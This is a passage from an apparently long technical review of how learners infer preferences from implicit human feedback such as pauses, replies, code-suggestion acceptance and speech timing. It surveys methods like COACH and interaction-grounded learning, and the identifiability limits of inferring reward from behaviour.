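| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad and punish the same step if the dog had been alright or good. A learner that treats every rating as depending only on the step would have contradictory data, and might attribute the contradictions to careless raters.

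MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

advantage of an action = value of the action − average value of what the learner currently does.

Suppose the shortest route is worth 10, the detour 6 and the route through the green 0. For a dog that always cuts through the green, the detour has an advantage of 6 − 0 = +6. For a dog that always takes the shortest route, the detour has an advantage of 6 − 10 = −4. If the learner adds the value of its own earlier behaviour back to each rating, it gets 6 for the detour both times, so the ratings no longer conflict. A learner that didn't do this would average the two ratings to +1.

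The advantage doesn't fit the ratings perfectly. It is zero for a dog that always takes the detour, yet people rated that dog lowest. They may have expected it to improve after two rounds of training and marked it down when it didn't. That would fit an earlier finding, cited by Jeon and colleagues, that people reward a learner for doing better than they expected. If so, the learner needs to know what the trainer expected, which is harder to find out than its own past behaviour.

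If feedback does follow the advantage, praise should fade as the learner improves, because an action that the learner always takes has an advantage of zero. Silence late in training then means "carry on". A learner that takes the missing praise as criticism could unlearn what it has just been taught. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, avoids this by using feedback to adjust the learner's current behaviour directly:

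change in behaviour = learning rate × feedback × (the adjustment that makes the last action more likely).

In COACH, praise makes an action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence leaves its likelihood unchanged. If people's feedback equals the action's advantage on average, COACH converges to behaviour that no small change would improve. A small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds learned five behaviours this way. Because people take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, the algorithm applies each piece of feedback to an action from several steps earlier.

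COACH does not learn from silence. SABL does, but it ignores how good or bad an action was. A later version of SABL, in *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks* (2019), combines parts of both. The probabilities of praise, punishment and silence depend on the advantage of the learner's last action, calculated from values that only the teacher knows.

### Signals with no labels at all

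In all of these methods, the learner at least knows that praise is meant as praise. Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues dropped this assumption too in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, where the learner receives signals from a person without knowing what any of them mean.

*The Open Vault Challenge* (Grizou, 2019) presents the problem as a puzzle. A person opens a vault by entering a four-digit code without pressing any digits. The screen colours some digits yellow and the rest grey, and the person presses a button for the colour of the digit they have in mind. Only the person knows which of the unlabelled buttons stand for yellow, so the vault has to infer both the code and the colour each button stands for.

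It does this by testing each possible digit in turn. If the person is thinking of 7, then every press must have meant the colour that 7 had at the time, so each candidate digit gives every press a label. A particular button will have the same label each time under the right digit, but will usually seem to switch between yellow and grey under a wrong one. If the colours are random, the chance that a wrong digit gives the same label to six presses of one button is only 2 in 64, or about 3%. The digit with the most consistent labels is the best guess, and those labels also show what the buttons mean.

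The same idea works with signals that vary continuously, such as speech or brain activity. The system makes one labelled dataset for each hypothesis, with the same signals but different labels. It then looks for the dataset in which the signals predict the labels best.

Suppose the person wants either the cheapest trips or the fastest ones, and the travel assistant has no information about whether a pause is a good sign. It proposes each of four kinds of trip ten times.

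| Trip | If the person wants cheap trips | If the person wants fast trips | Pauses out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and fast | Good | Good | 8 |
| Cheap and slow | Good | Bad | 8 |
| Expensive and fast | Bad | Good | 2 |
| Expensive and slow | Bad | Bad | 2 |

If the person wants cheap trips, they paused over 16 of the 20 good trips and 4 of the 20 bad ones, so a pause is a fairly reliable sign of approval. If they want fast trips, they paused over 10 of the 20 good trips and 10 of the 20 bad ones, so a pause doesn't indicate approval or disapproval. Let q be both the probability that the person pauses over a good trip and the probability that they answer quickly when the trip is bad, and suppose the assistant considers every q from 0 to 1 equally likely. The odds that the person wants cheap trips rather than fast ones are then about 1,800 to 1. The assistant has learned from the same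 40 proposals both that the person wants cheap trips and that a pause signals approval, without any explicit answers.

#### When symmetric tasks defeat the method

Without the first and last rows, the assistant has proposed only trips that are cheap and slow or expensive and fast, so every proposal that is good under one hypothesis is bad under the other. Either the person wants cheap trips and pauses mark good trips with a reliability of 0.8, or they want fast trips and pauses mark bad trips with the same reliability. Both explanations fit the data equally well, and more proposals of the same kind will not separate them, because of the symmetry between a preference and its opposite described earlier.

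Trips that are both cheap and fast, or neither, break the tie. The two hypotheses agree about these trips, so the assistant knows whether each one is good or bad before it knows what the person wants, and it can use the person's response to learn what a pause means. A learner that already knew what its signals meant would have no reason to propose them. This assistant needs them as well as trips on which the hypotheses disagree, which it uses to learn the preference. *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* reports tests with synthetic data and real brain recordings from scalp electrodes, and finds that a machine has to consider its uncertainty about both the signals and the task to plan efficiently.

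For some pairs of tasks, the assistant has no proposal that could break the tie. If the question is just whether the person likes or dislikes a plan, the two hypotheses differ on the only thing the assistant can propose.

The method has other limits that matter more for pauses than for buttons. Grizou's thesis, *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames*, assumes that the machine has a limited set of possible tasks, including the one the person has in mind. If the right task is missing, the machine chooses the most consistent of the wrong ones. Someone pressing buttons to open a vault is also trying to communicate, whereas someone may pause over unfamiliar cities only because they have to look them up. Those pauses will be very consistent, so if "wants to visit unfamiliar cities" is on the assistant's list, the assistant may choose it over the person's actual preference. Consistency shows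 that the signal has a regular cause, but not that the cause is a preference.

### Interaction-grounded learning

Testing every possible task is impractical when there are too many to list. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list with the assumption that acting at random does badly.

Their learner sees a situation, takes an action and receives feedback, which could be anything from a gesture to an image. It never sees whether the action succeeded. It learns a policy, which chooses actions, together with a reward decoder, which turns each piece of feedback into a number between 0 and 1. The method rests on three assumptions:

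- The feedback depends only on whether the action succeeded. Once we know that, the situation and the action tell us nothing more about what the feedback will be.
- Some available decoder can tell feedback after success from feedback after failure.
- The learner knows a policy that does badly, such as choosing at random.

The learner then looks for the policy and decoder that make the decoded feedback as different as possible from what random actions produce. Its score is

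average decoded reward of the policy − average decoded reward of random actions.

Under the first assumption, this equals

(success rate of the policy − success rate of random actions) × (average decoder output after success − average decoder output after failure).

A product of two numbers can be large and positive in two ways, because both factors can be positive or both can be negative. In the first case, the learner has a correct decoder and a good policy. In the second, it has a reversed decoder, which takes failure for success, and a policy that fails as often as possible. Suppose there are ten actions, one of which is right, so that random choice succeeds 10% of the time. With a perfect decoder and a perfect policy, the score is

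(1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0) = 0.9.

With everything reversed, it is

(0 − 0.1) × (0 − 1) = 0.1.

The learner picks the first because a policy has much more room to rise above 10% than to fall below it. Change the success rate of random actions and the preference changes with it:

| Random success rate | Score when correct | Score when reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.8 |

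If random actions succeed 50% of the time, the learner cannot tell the correct decoder from the reversed one. At 80%, it will prefer the reversed decoder and learn to fail. The learner therefore needs the third assumption to identify the correct decoder. If success is always possible and failure always avoidable, random actions have to fail more than half the time.

Xie and colleagues prove that a learner with enough data will find a policy close to the best available if the three assumptions hold. They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The learner guessed which digit an image showed and received another handwritten digit as feedback, a 1 if the guess was right and a 0 if it was wrong. It learned to recognise most digits without being told which feedback digit meant a correct guess. The test was designed so that the feedback satisfied the first assumption.

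Human reactions often depend on the action itself as well as on whether it succeeded. For example, people pause longer over longer plans whether or not they like them. This can badly mislead the learner. Suppose the feedback reveals which of the ten actions the learner took. A decoder could output 1 whenever it detects the third action, and a policy could take the third action every time. The decoded reward would average 1 for the policy and 0.1 for random actions. The difference, 0.9, is the same score the correct solution gets.

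*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, a 2022 extension, allows the feedback to contain the action. The learner interprets feedback separately for each action, so it can't succeed just by recognising the action. The method still requires that the feedback not depend on the situation in other ways, and that random actions rarely succeed. An assistant could use it to account for long plans causing long pauses. It would not help if a person pauses more in the evening and also likes different plans then.

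### What each method assumes in place of labels

| Method | Assumption | How it can get the sign wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SABL | Explicit feedback has its usual meaning, and the learner knows the trainer's habits | The trainer has the opposite habit |
| I-SABL | Explicit feedback has its usual meaning, and habits don't change | The trainer changes habits during training |
| Meta-choice | The person knows what follows from each response, including silence | The person expects a different default |
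| COACH | Feedback compares an action with the learner's current behaviour | The trainer compares it with something else |
| Consistency of labels | The right task is on the list, and the candidates sometimes agree | The right task is missing, or something else causes a regular signal |
| Interaction-grounded learning | Random actions usually fail, and feedback depends on success | Random actions usually succeed |

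For the travel assistant, I-SABL's assumptions are probably the easiest to meet. People sometimes say "yes" or "no" to a plan, and even a few such answers can help the assistant start to learn what their silences mean. Consistency could help an assistant that never gets an answer, provided it can propose some trips that are good or bad under every preference on its list. The assumption that success is rare suits a task with one right answer out of ten, but it is harder to meet here because a travel company will usually have filtered out the bad plans before anyone sees them. If customers would be happy with 80% of the remaining plans, a learner that treats random proposals as examples of bad ones will do worse than one that ignores the feedback.

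## Implicit feedback in conversations with language models

A conversational travel assistant can learn from more than pauses and yes-or-no answers. A user's reply to a language model is usually their next request, but it often also shows what they thought of the last answer. Someone who asks "Could you label the y-axis?" implies that the first plot lacked something. Developers can collect such reactions without asking for ratings. They can also record behaviour outside the text, such as copying an answer or leaving.

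| Behaviour | Reading in favour of the last answer | Reading against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | The answer helped the person see what to ask for | The answer missed the point |
| Asking a follow-up question | The answer made them curious | The answer left something out |
| Correcting a detail | The rest is worth keeping | The detail is wrong |
| Changing the topic | They have what they needed | They have given up |
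| Leaving | They have what they needed | They have given up |
| Copying the answer | They mean to use it | They want to check it elsewhere |
| Editing the answer | It was worth the effort | It needed fixing |
| Interrupting | They have heard enough to act | The answer is going wrong |

A correction is the clearest of these signals, since it counts against at least the detail it mentions. Researchers have disagreed about several of the others. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) lists switching to another task as a sign that the model has failed, and moving on to the next objective as a sign that it has done well. A log may not show which of the two happened. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) counts a request for missing information as negative feedback, but does not count an ordinary follow-up as feedback at all. A labeller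 therefore has to judge whether the answer should already have covered what the user is asking.

### Rewarding a chatbot for getting replies

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of very simple signals, using 3.1 million messages that the chatbot BlenderBot had sent to the public, along with people's replies. One signal was whether the person replied at all, with any reply counting as a sign that the message was good. Others were based on the length or mood of the reply.

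For each signal, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a message would get that kind of reply. BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate messages, and the classifier picked the one with the highest score. Crowdworkers compared the chosen messages with BlenderBot's usual ones. The "lead" in the table is the percentage of comparisons the chosen messages won minus the percentage they lost.

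| What the classifier predicted | Lead over the usual messages | Controversial messages | Unfriendly messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (usual messages) | – | 17% | 9% |
| Any reply | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| A positive or neutral reply of at least 5 words | +8.5 | 13% | 6% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Choosing messages that would get any reply made the chatbot more controversial but no more popular. Pang and colleagues suggest that it may have provoked people into answering, much as posts on X seem to attract replies from people who disagree with them. Long replies can also be angry ones. Crowdworkers preferred messages chosen for long replies by the largest margin, but those messages were also more often unfriendly.

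The signal that combined joy and length halved the share of controversial messages. But it marks some good conversations as bad, because someone who describes a bad day or an injustice may get a helpful answer and still not reply with joy. Pang and colleagues warn that a chatbot with fewer controversial messages might also avoid serious subjects.

### Letting the model label the next message

The content of a reply provides more information than its length or mood. Chen and colleagues had a model read its past conversations, judge from each person's next message whether its action had gone well, and train on those judgments. Their method depends on people expressing approval and frustration in similar words across tasks. A model can therefore recognise "not again" as a complaint even if it can't do the task.

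They tested this with a game in which a person and a model both see the same ten abstract shapes. The person knows which three to five of them are targets and describes them in writing, usually a few at a time. The model can only select and deselect shapes. The game succeeds if the model has selected all the targets and nothing else within 20 turns.

The model was IDEFICS2-8B, which can process images and text. Chen and colleagues first trained it on 25 games between people, then let it play with crowdworkers. After each round of about 330 games, the original version of IDEFICS2-8B labelled every action using the conversation that followed, without being told which shapes were targets. One version of the method used positive and negative labels, and another added a neutral label.

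The labelling prompt lists corrections and words such as "no" and "undo" as typical of negative feedback, and "good", "yes" and moving on to the next stage as typical of positive feedback. It also contains the instruction "Lean towards negative if it sounds neutral." This matters most when there are only two labels, because a neutral-sounding message then has to count for or against the action. The prompt thus sets a rule for labelling two ambiguous behaviours, moving on and sending an unclear message.

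The effect of the second rule depends on what the learner does with negative labels. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of training:

- Filtered fine-tuning trains the model to repeat actions with a positive label and discards the rest. An unclear message costs the model an example but doesn't teach it that the action was wrong.
- Reinforcement learning gives a positive label a reward of 1, a neutral label 0 and a negative label −0.1. An unclear message that gets a negative label slightly discourages the action.
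- KTO, a method for learning from separate good and bad examples, makes positively labelled actions more likely and negatively labelled ones less likely.

For reinforcement learning, the strength of each push is

reward × c,

where c is 1 for positive labels. For negative labels, c is the current probability of the action divided by its probability when the model took it. If that probability has fallen from 40% to 4%, c is 0.1 and the push shrinks from −0.1 to −0.01. Without this correction, the model could keep reducing the probability of an action that it had already almost stopped taking.

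Filtered fine-tuning with two labels worked best. Over six rounds, the share of successful games rose from 31% to 82%, and the average game shortened from 8.9 turns to 6.7. In the last round, the researchers brought back the starting model, which had learned only from the 25 games between people, to check whether people had simply learned to give better descriptions. It succeeded in 33% of games, almost the same as at the start, so the improvement came from the later training.

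The methods that also used negative labels did worse. Chen and colleagues point out that a negative label, like an error response in the brain, doesn't show which action would have been right. Their best method never trained on negative labels, so leaning towards negative when labelling was a cautious rule. When they checked the labels against human judgements, people had judged over 90% of the actions labelled positive to be positive or neutral.

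The rule about moving on also suited the game, because a person who ignored a wrong selection would have to return to it later and get the model to fix it before the game could succeed. In ordinary conversation, nothing forces a person who is unhappy with an answer to come back to it. The model learned only to play this game, so the results do not show that the method would improve a general assistant.

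### Feedback in real chat logs

Liu, Zhang and Choi studied ordinary conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. LMSYS users were mostly trying out and comparing chatbots, while WildChat users had free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. The researchers read 109 conversations and labelled each message after the first as positive feedback, one of four kinds of negative feedback, or no feedback.

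In WildChat, people gave feedback in their second message in 30 of 34 cases, and in 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare. This is another reason not to count every reply as a good sign, although people may continue a social chat for different reasons than they continue a task.

In both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read examples, they found people praising a model for complying with an inappropriate request, sometimes to encourage it to go further. These people did like the answers, but a developer who trains on their praise would teach the model to satisfy requests that the developer wants it to refuse. Chen and colleagues did not have this problem, because their players wanted only to finish the game.

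Liu, Zhang and Choi therefore concentrated on negative feedback, and asked whether its content could improve a model. They collected answers that users had complained about and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new ones. They gave it only the original request in one condition, and added the first answer and the complaint in the other. They then trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations with new answers of each kind.

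They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions written by researchers, and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench. GPT-4 scored the answers. These are the results for training on WildChat, where higher is better:

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
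| Original answers, with praise as good and complaints as bad | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints, written without seeing the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written after seeing the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Most of Mistral's improvement came from copying a stronger model, since Mistral also improved with random requests. Comparing the last two rows shows what the complaints added. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised both models' scores on the short questions and lowered both on the hard ones. With LMSYS data, it raised Vicuna's score on the short questions, made no difference to Mistral's, and again lowered both on the hard ones.

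One explanation Liu, Zhang and Choi offer is that WildBench requests are already clear and detailed. A complaint often reveals something the first request left out. If a person asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan, a model trained to give the vegan recipe straight away learns to guess unstated wishes. Such guessing could help with a vague question but make the model follow a precise one less closely.

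Errors in detecting the feedback may also have contributed. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to detect it. On the conversations they had labelled in full, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. The "complaints" in the training data therefore probably included many messages that weren't complaints.

### Can a judge see what the feedback fixed?

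In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied to these results in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that feedback does improve answers, but that the language models used as judges often fail to detect the improvement.

The researchers first created answers with known faults. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult requests and had another model insert four kinds of error, which gave 2,000 faulty answers. One kind of error was leaving out a crucial detail, such as the condition that stops a database command from deleting every user. The model that inserted each error also wrote feedback about it, as if from a user. The researchers then asked a large and a small model to improve the answers, with and without the feedback. They repeated this with 1,000 examples of negative feedback from real conversations.

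A judge model that saw the feedback decided whether each new answer fixed the problem. In a separate test, the judge saw only the request and the two new answers, and chose the better one. The last column covers only cases where the answer written with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not.

| Source of the feedback | Model improving the answer | Fixed with feedback | Fixed without feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
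|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | Large | 95.6% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| Inserted errors | Small | 77.9% | 42.7% | 80.9% |
| Real conversations | Large | 89% | 70% | 34% |
| Real conversations | Small | 53% | 26% | 54% |

Feedback helped in every row, but the judge often failed to choose the answer that fixed the problem. Across all inserted errors, the judge preferred the large model's answer written without feedback in 37.8% of cases, preferred the one written with feedback in 27.2%, and called the rest ties.

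Don-Yehiya and colleagues think a model tends to be a poor judge of problems it could not have fixed unaided. To test this, they had a large model judge pairs of answers from a small one, where only one answer in each pair had fixed the error. The large model chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it had been able to fix the same error without feedback, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the feedback.

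The evidence from inserted errors is strong because the researchers knew what was wrong, and human checkers agreed well with the judge about what had been fixed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). However, the simulated users also knew exactly what was wrong, which real users often don't.

The evidence from real conversations is weaker. There the judge decided only whether an answer had addressed the complaint, and addressing a complaint is easier for a model that has read it. An answer could do this without being better overall. People who checked these decisions agreed with the judge only slightly more than expected by chance (kappa = 0.24).

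The argument about judges explains some of the earlier results better than others. Liu, Zhang and Choi also used a reward model to compare GPT-4o-mini's new answers directly. On LMSYS data, answers generated with access to the complaint won only 19% of comparisons when the judge was given just the original request, and 48% when it was also given the complaint. Without the complaint, the judge has less information about what the person wanted, so it can miss an improvement.

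The lower WildBench scores are harder to explain this way, because those models were answering new requests, with no earlier complaint for the judge to overlook. Correcting one person's answer is also a different use of feedback from training a model to answer everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge this difference by having a model remove complaints that reflect personal taste, such as the one about vegan pasta, and this filter kept only 47.9% of the real feedback. Both sets of results are consistent with complaints being useful for repairing the answer that prompted them. It remains doubtful whether complaints improve a model's later answers to other people, since the 2026 experiments did not train a model on complaints.

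In both studies, it was mostly clear whether the feedback was positive or negative. It was harder to tell which part of the answer a complaint was about and whether other people would share it.

### Accepting suggestions in coding assistants

Coding assistants seem to offer a simpler signal, because a programmer can accept or dismiss each suggestion. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Ziegler and colleagues in which the share of suggestions that developers accepted predicted how productive they felt better than other measures of use did. Acceptance is therefore a reasonable sign of satisfaction, but developers can feel productive even when the code is wrong.

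Dismissals are harder to interpret. Suppose a designer trains an assistant with a reward of +1 for an accepted suggestion, −0.5 for a dismissed one and 0 for showing nothing. The assistant should make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above one in three. At exactly one in three, the average reward is 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 0.5 = 0, the same as for showing nothing.

Now suppose programmers read 60% of suggestions and accept half of those. Out of 100 suggestions, they accept 30, reject 30 and type straight past the other 40 without looking. If the assistant counts all 70 as rejections, its average reward is

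0.30 × 1 − 0.70 × 0.5 = −0.05,

and it will learn to stop making suggestions. If it could identify the 40 that nobody read and give them a reward of zero, the average would be

0.30 × 1 − 0.30 × 0.5 = +0.15.

Treating a code suggestion as rejected when the programmer wasn't paying attention to it reverses the conclusion about whether the suggestions are welcome. Some acceptances are misleading too, because a programmer may accept a suggestion to see it in place and then delete it. An assistant could check whether the code is still there an hour later, though programmers also delete good code when their plans change.

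### Keystrokes, idle time and revisits

Software can record behaviour in much finer detail than messages and acceptances. Three studies from 2026 logged what people did while working with a language model and related these records to different outcomes.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues wanted to predict overreliance, which they define as accepting a model's mistakes. They had 77 people use a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot gave them plausible false information. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and any inactivity longer than three seconds. The researchers grouped similar stretches of behaviour and checked how much false information the people in each group included in their work.

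Pauses were associated with both lower and higher reliance on the chatbot. In the article and trip tasks, people who paused now and then while scrolling through the instructions at the start tended to rely on it less. In the survival task, one group of nine people was inactive for a long time, then typed and deleted text in the chat window. They tended to rely on it more. The researchers think that these people had doubts, asked about them and then accepted the answer anyway. This evidence is only suggestive, because the groups were small and the researchers inferred the thoughts behind the behaviour. Still, it shows why a long pause before acceptance need not mean that the person rejected anything or successfully checked the answer.

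Copying was more consistent. In the trip task, people who relied heavily on the chatbot copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. A system that treated copying as approval would have learned more from the heavy users, even though they checked the chatbot's answers less.

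*TraceMind* (Mei, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people had taken in what they produced with a chatbot's help. Sixty-two people wrote an announcement or an advertisement for a roommate, then took a test on the contents of their own drafts. The test covered 1,187 pieces of information in total, each of which the person tested had either recognised correctly or not.

People who returned to a piece of information, clicked near it or edited it were more likely to recognise it later. For information that came from the chatbot, the rate of correct answers was 67.7% if the person never edited it, 76.3% after one round of editing and 79.4% after several. Copying the chatbot's exact words rather than rephrasing them made no real difference (73.7% correct versus 74.5%).

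The researchers also trained a model to predict recognition from the traces. Given one piece of information that a person had recognised and one they had not, the model ranked the recognised one higher about 81% of the time. A simpler model that used only totals, such as viewing time and number of clicks, was right 62% of the time. Much of the improvement came from tracking each piece of information as it moved from the chat into the draft and changed wording.

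Given these results, edits and second looks are fairly good evidence of attention. But neither shows whether people like or dislike what they read, because they can attend closely to a sentence they like or to one they are trying to repair.

The third study found that the pace of a conversation depends partly on what people expect. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people do three tasks with one of six language models. Some read an accurate description of their model, while others read that it was a more capable or a less capable model. The researchers logged keystrokes, deletions, idle time and the time between messages.

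In the last task, inventing funny acronyms, people who had read an inflated description of the model sent more messages than those who had read an unflattering one, and their messages were shorter and closer together. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used, but the description had no significant effect. The time between messages could therefore reflect a person's opinion of the model before the conversation began.

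The difference in pace was weak or inconsistent in the first two tasks. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the difference may have grown in the acronym task because acronyms leave more to the user or because people had been working for longer. An assistant that learned one person's usual pace could correct for some of this, but it would have to relearn that pace whenever the person's expectations changed.

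### Pauses in spoken conversation

In speech, an assistant has to interpret a pause while it is still happening. Suppose the person says "The train is fine" and stops for a second. If the assistant takes the pause as the end of the reply, it may book the whole trip before the person adds "but not that hotel".

The simplest approach is to wait for a fixed length of silence. Suppose that half of all silences mark the end of what a person wanted to say. Of the other half, 30% last longer than one second and 5% longer than two. After one second of silence, the probability that the person has finished is

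0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 77%,

and after two seconds it is 95%. A short limit makes the assistant interrupt people, and a long one makes it slow to answer.

The words before the silence help to resolve this. If the person has just said "I'd like to travel to", the probability that they have finished might be only 5% at first, rising to 15% after one second of silence and 51% after two. The assistant should therefore wait much longer than it would after a complete sentence.

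Newer systems learn this judgement from recorded conversations. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 "full-duplex" models, which listen and speak at the same time. These models continually decide whether to speak or stay silent. Some make the decision explicit by producing a marker for silence or for the start of speech. One also has a marker for backchannels, the short sounds such as "mm-hm" that listeners make to show they are following, without trying to take a turn.

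The test used 4,691 short pieces of conversation, just over half of them from real recordings. Two of its measures show how hard pauses still are for models: how often a model stayed silent while the person had more to say, and how often it began a proper answer within the expected time.

| Model | Waited when it should | Answered on time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 99.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 98.0% | 38.3% |
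| Raon-SpeechChat | 51.7% | 65.2% |
| Mini-Omni2 | 8.7% | 12.0% |

Raon-SpeechChat answered on time most often, but it also spoke during almost half of the pauses where it should have waited. The models from large companies rarely interrupted but were usually not on time. The average success rate across all models was 60.9% when the right moment to answer came after a delay, but 8.0% when it came immediately. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models seem to have learned a habitual delay instead of adapting to the situation.

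The models also had to interpret sounds that people made while the models were talking. The ten models that could take this part of the test each stopped for real interruptions at least 94.7% of the time. A backchannel is more ambiguous, because it can mean "go on", "I know this already" or "I'm not following". Models usually kept talking in all three cases, which was the right immediate response. When they kept talking, they continued appropriately 73.3% of the time if the person simply wanted them to go on, but they shortened what they were saying only 4.5% of the time if the person wanted a shorter version, and simplified it only 5.7% of the time if the person wanted a simpler one.

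## What behaviour alone cannot settle, and when to ask

Someone who hears an ambiguous "mm-hm" can ask, "Am I going too fast?" An assistant could do the same, but questions interrupt people, so it helps to know which doubts more observation would resolve and which would remain however long the assistant watched.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

What people do depends on what they want and on how they turn wants into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) showed that behaviour alone is not enough to separate the two, even with a preference for simple explanations.

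Armstrong and Mindermann call the second part a planner. It turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what the person does in every situation, so the planner contains all of the person's rationality, habits and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a person if together they produce that person's policy. Their analysis assumes that the learner already knows the whole policy, so further observation would add nothing.

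Suppose the travel assistant knows exactly which plans a person will accept or refuse, and when they will pause. All of these pairs fit:

| How the person decides | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| Does whatever has the highest reward | 1 for whatever they in fact do in each situation, 0 for anything else |
| Does whatever has the lowest reward | −1 for whatever they in fact do, 0 for anything else |
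| Follows fixed habits, whatever the rewards are | Nothing; every outcome has a reward of 0 |
| Mostly picks what they like, but finds it hard to refuse | Cheap hotels and late trains |
| As in the row above, but treats every reward as its negative | Expensive hotels and early trains |

The first row pairs full rationality with one reward function, and the second pairs full anti-rationality with the opposite reward function. The last row reverses both parts of the row above it, and the two minus signs cancel, as they did when both β and the reward changed sign. The third row would fit the behaviour with any reward function, because the habits ignore reward. So every reward function is compatible with every possible behaviour.

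When many explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Running a compatible planner on its reward function gives the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The pairs in the first three rows each need only a few lines beyond a program for the policy. For the first row, those lines give an action a reward of 1 if it matches the policy and then pick the action with the highest reward. All three pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.

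To show that simplicity favours the wrong pairs, they must also show that the sensible explanation in the fourth row is more complex. They argue that it is, because it has to specify the size of every bias and account for details such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. But they offer this only as a conjecture, and it leaves a gap because a person's behaviour is complicated too, so a long, sensible explanation could still be the shortest one that produces it.

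The argument about reversed pairs doesn't depend on the conjecture. Swapping "highest" for "lowest" and flipping the sign of every reward barely changes the length of a program. Any small difference would come from the programming language, not from what the person wants.

Knowing how an agent works inside doesn't always help either. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Armstrong describes a simple machine that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then keeps pressing another. We know its complete program, but three accounts of its behaviour still make sense. It may want to press the first button, with the switch forcing it to stop. It may want to press the second, with the switch freeing it to do so. Or the switch may change what it enjoys.

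### How far modest assumptions go

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner can infer preferences only if it has what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that it cannot get these from observation. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and think her cards will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his manner, that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites in this hand, but the call is consistent with both. We could tell which goal she has by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only if we assume that she tries to get what she wants.

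A few such assumptions remove most of the strange pairs. Assuming that people care about outcomes, and not about matching their own policy, rules out the first two rows of the table. Assuming that they want something, and choose it more often than its opposite, also rules out the third and fifth. Some odd mixtures remain, such as a person who follows habit in half of all situations and seeks reward in the rest, but these assumptions are good enough for many practical purposes. They let a system treat a deliberate click or push as a sign of what someone wants.

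The reply is much weaker when the signal is a pause. Suppose a person accepts 100 plans in a row and pauses before 40 of them. They may dislike those 40 and be too polite to refuse. Or they may like all 100 and pause to check the 40 complicated ones. Their answers match their preferences 60% of the time under the first explanation and 100% under the second, so assuming only that answers match preferences more often than not doesn't rule out either.

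The stronger assumption that each answer has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, would settle the matter, because the chance of 40 or more wrong answers would then be far below one in a billion. But the assistant would still need to know whether this person's answers are that reliable. It might find out by looking at which trips they cancelled later. The assumption therefore replaces a question about pauses with a question about answers, which is easier to check.

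### When the observation model is wrong

A learner's assumptions can be wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the true relationship between preferences and behaviour as practically impossible to capture fully with a simple model. The important question is which errors do serious damage.

#### Delay that looks like indifference

In another post on the same forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe a learner that watches Alice put off writing a paper. She has nine days, and each day she either works or waits. Working lowers her utility by 1, and finishing brings a reward that the learner has to infer. A fully rational person would do the work on the first day or never, since waiting gains nothing. So if Alice waits, a learner that assumes she is fully rational infers that she doesn't care much about the paper.

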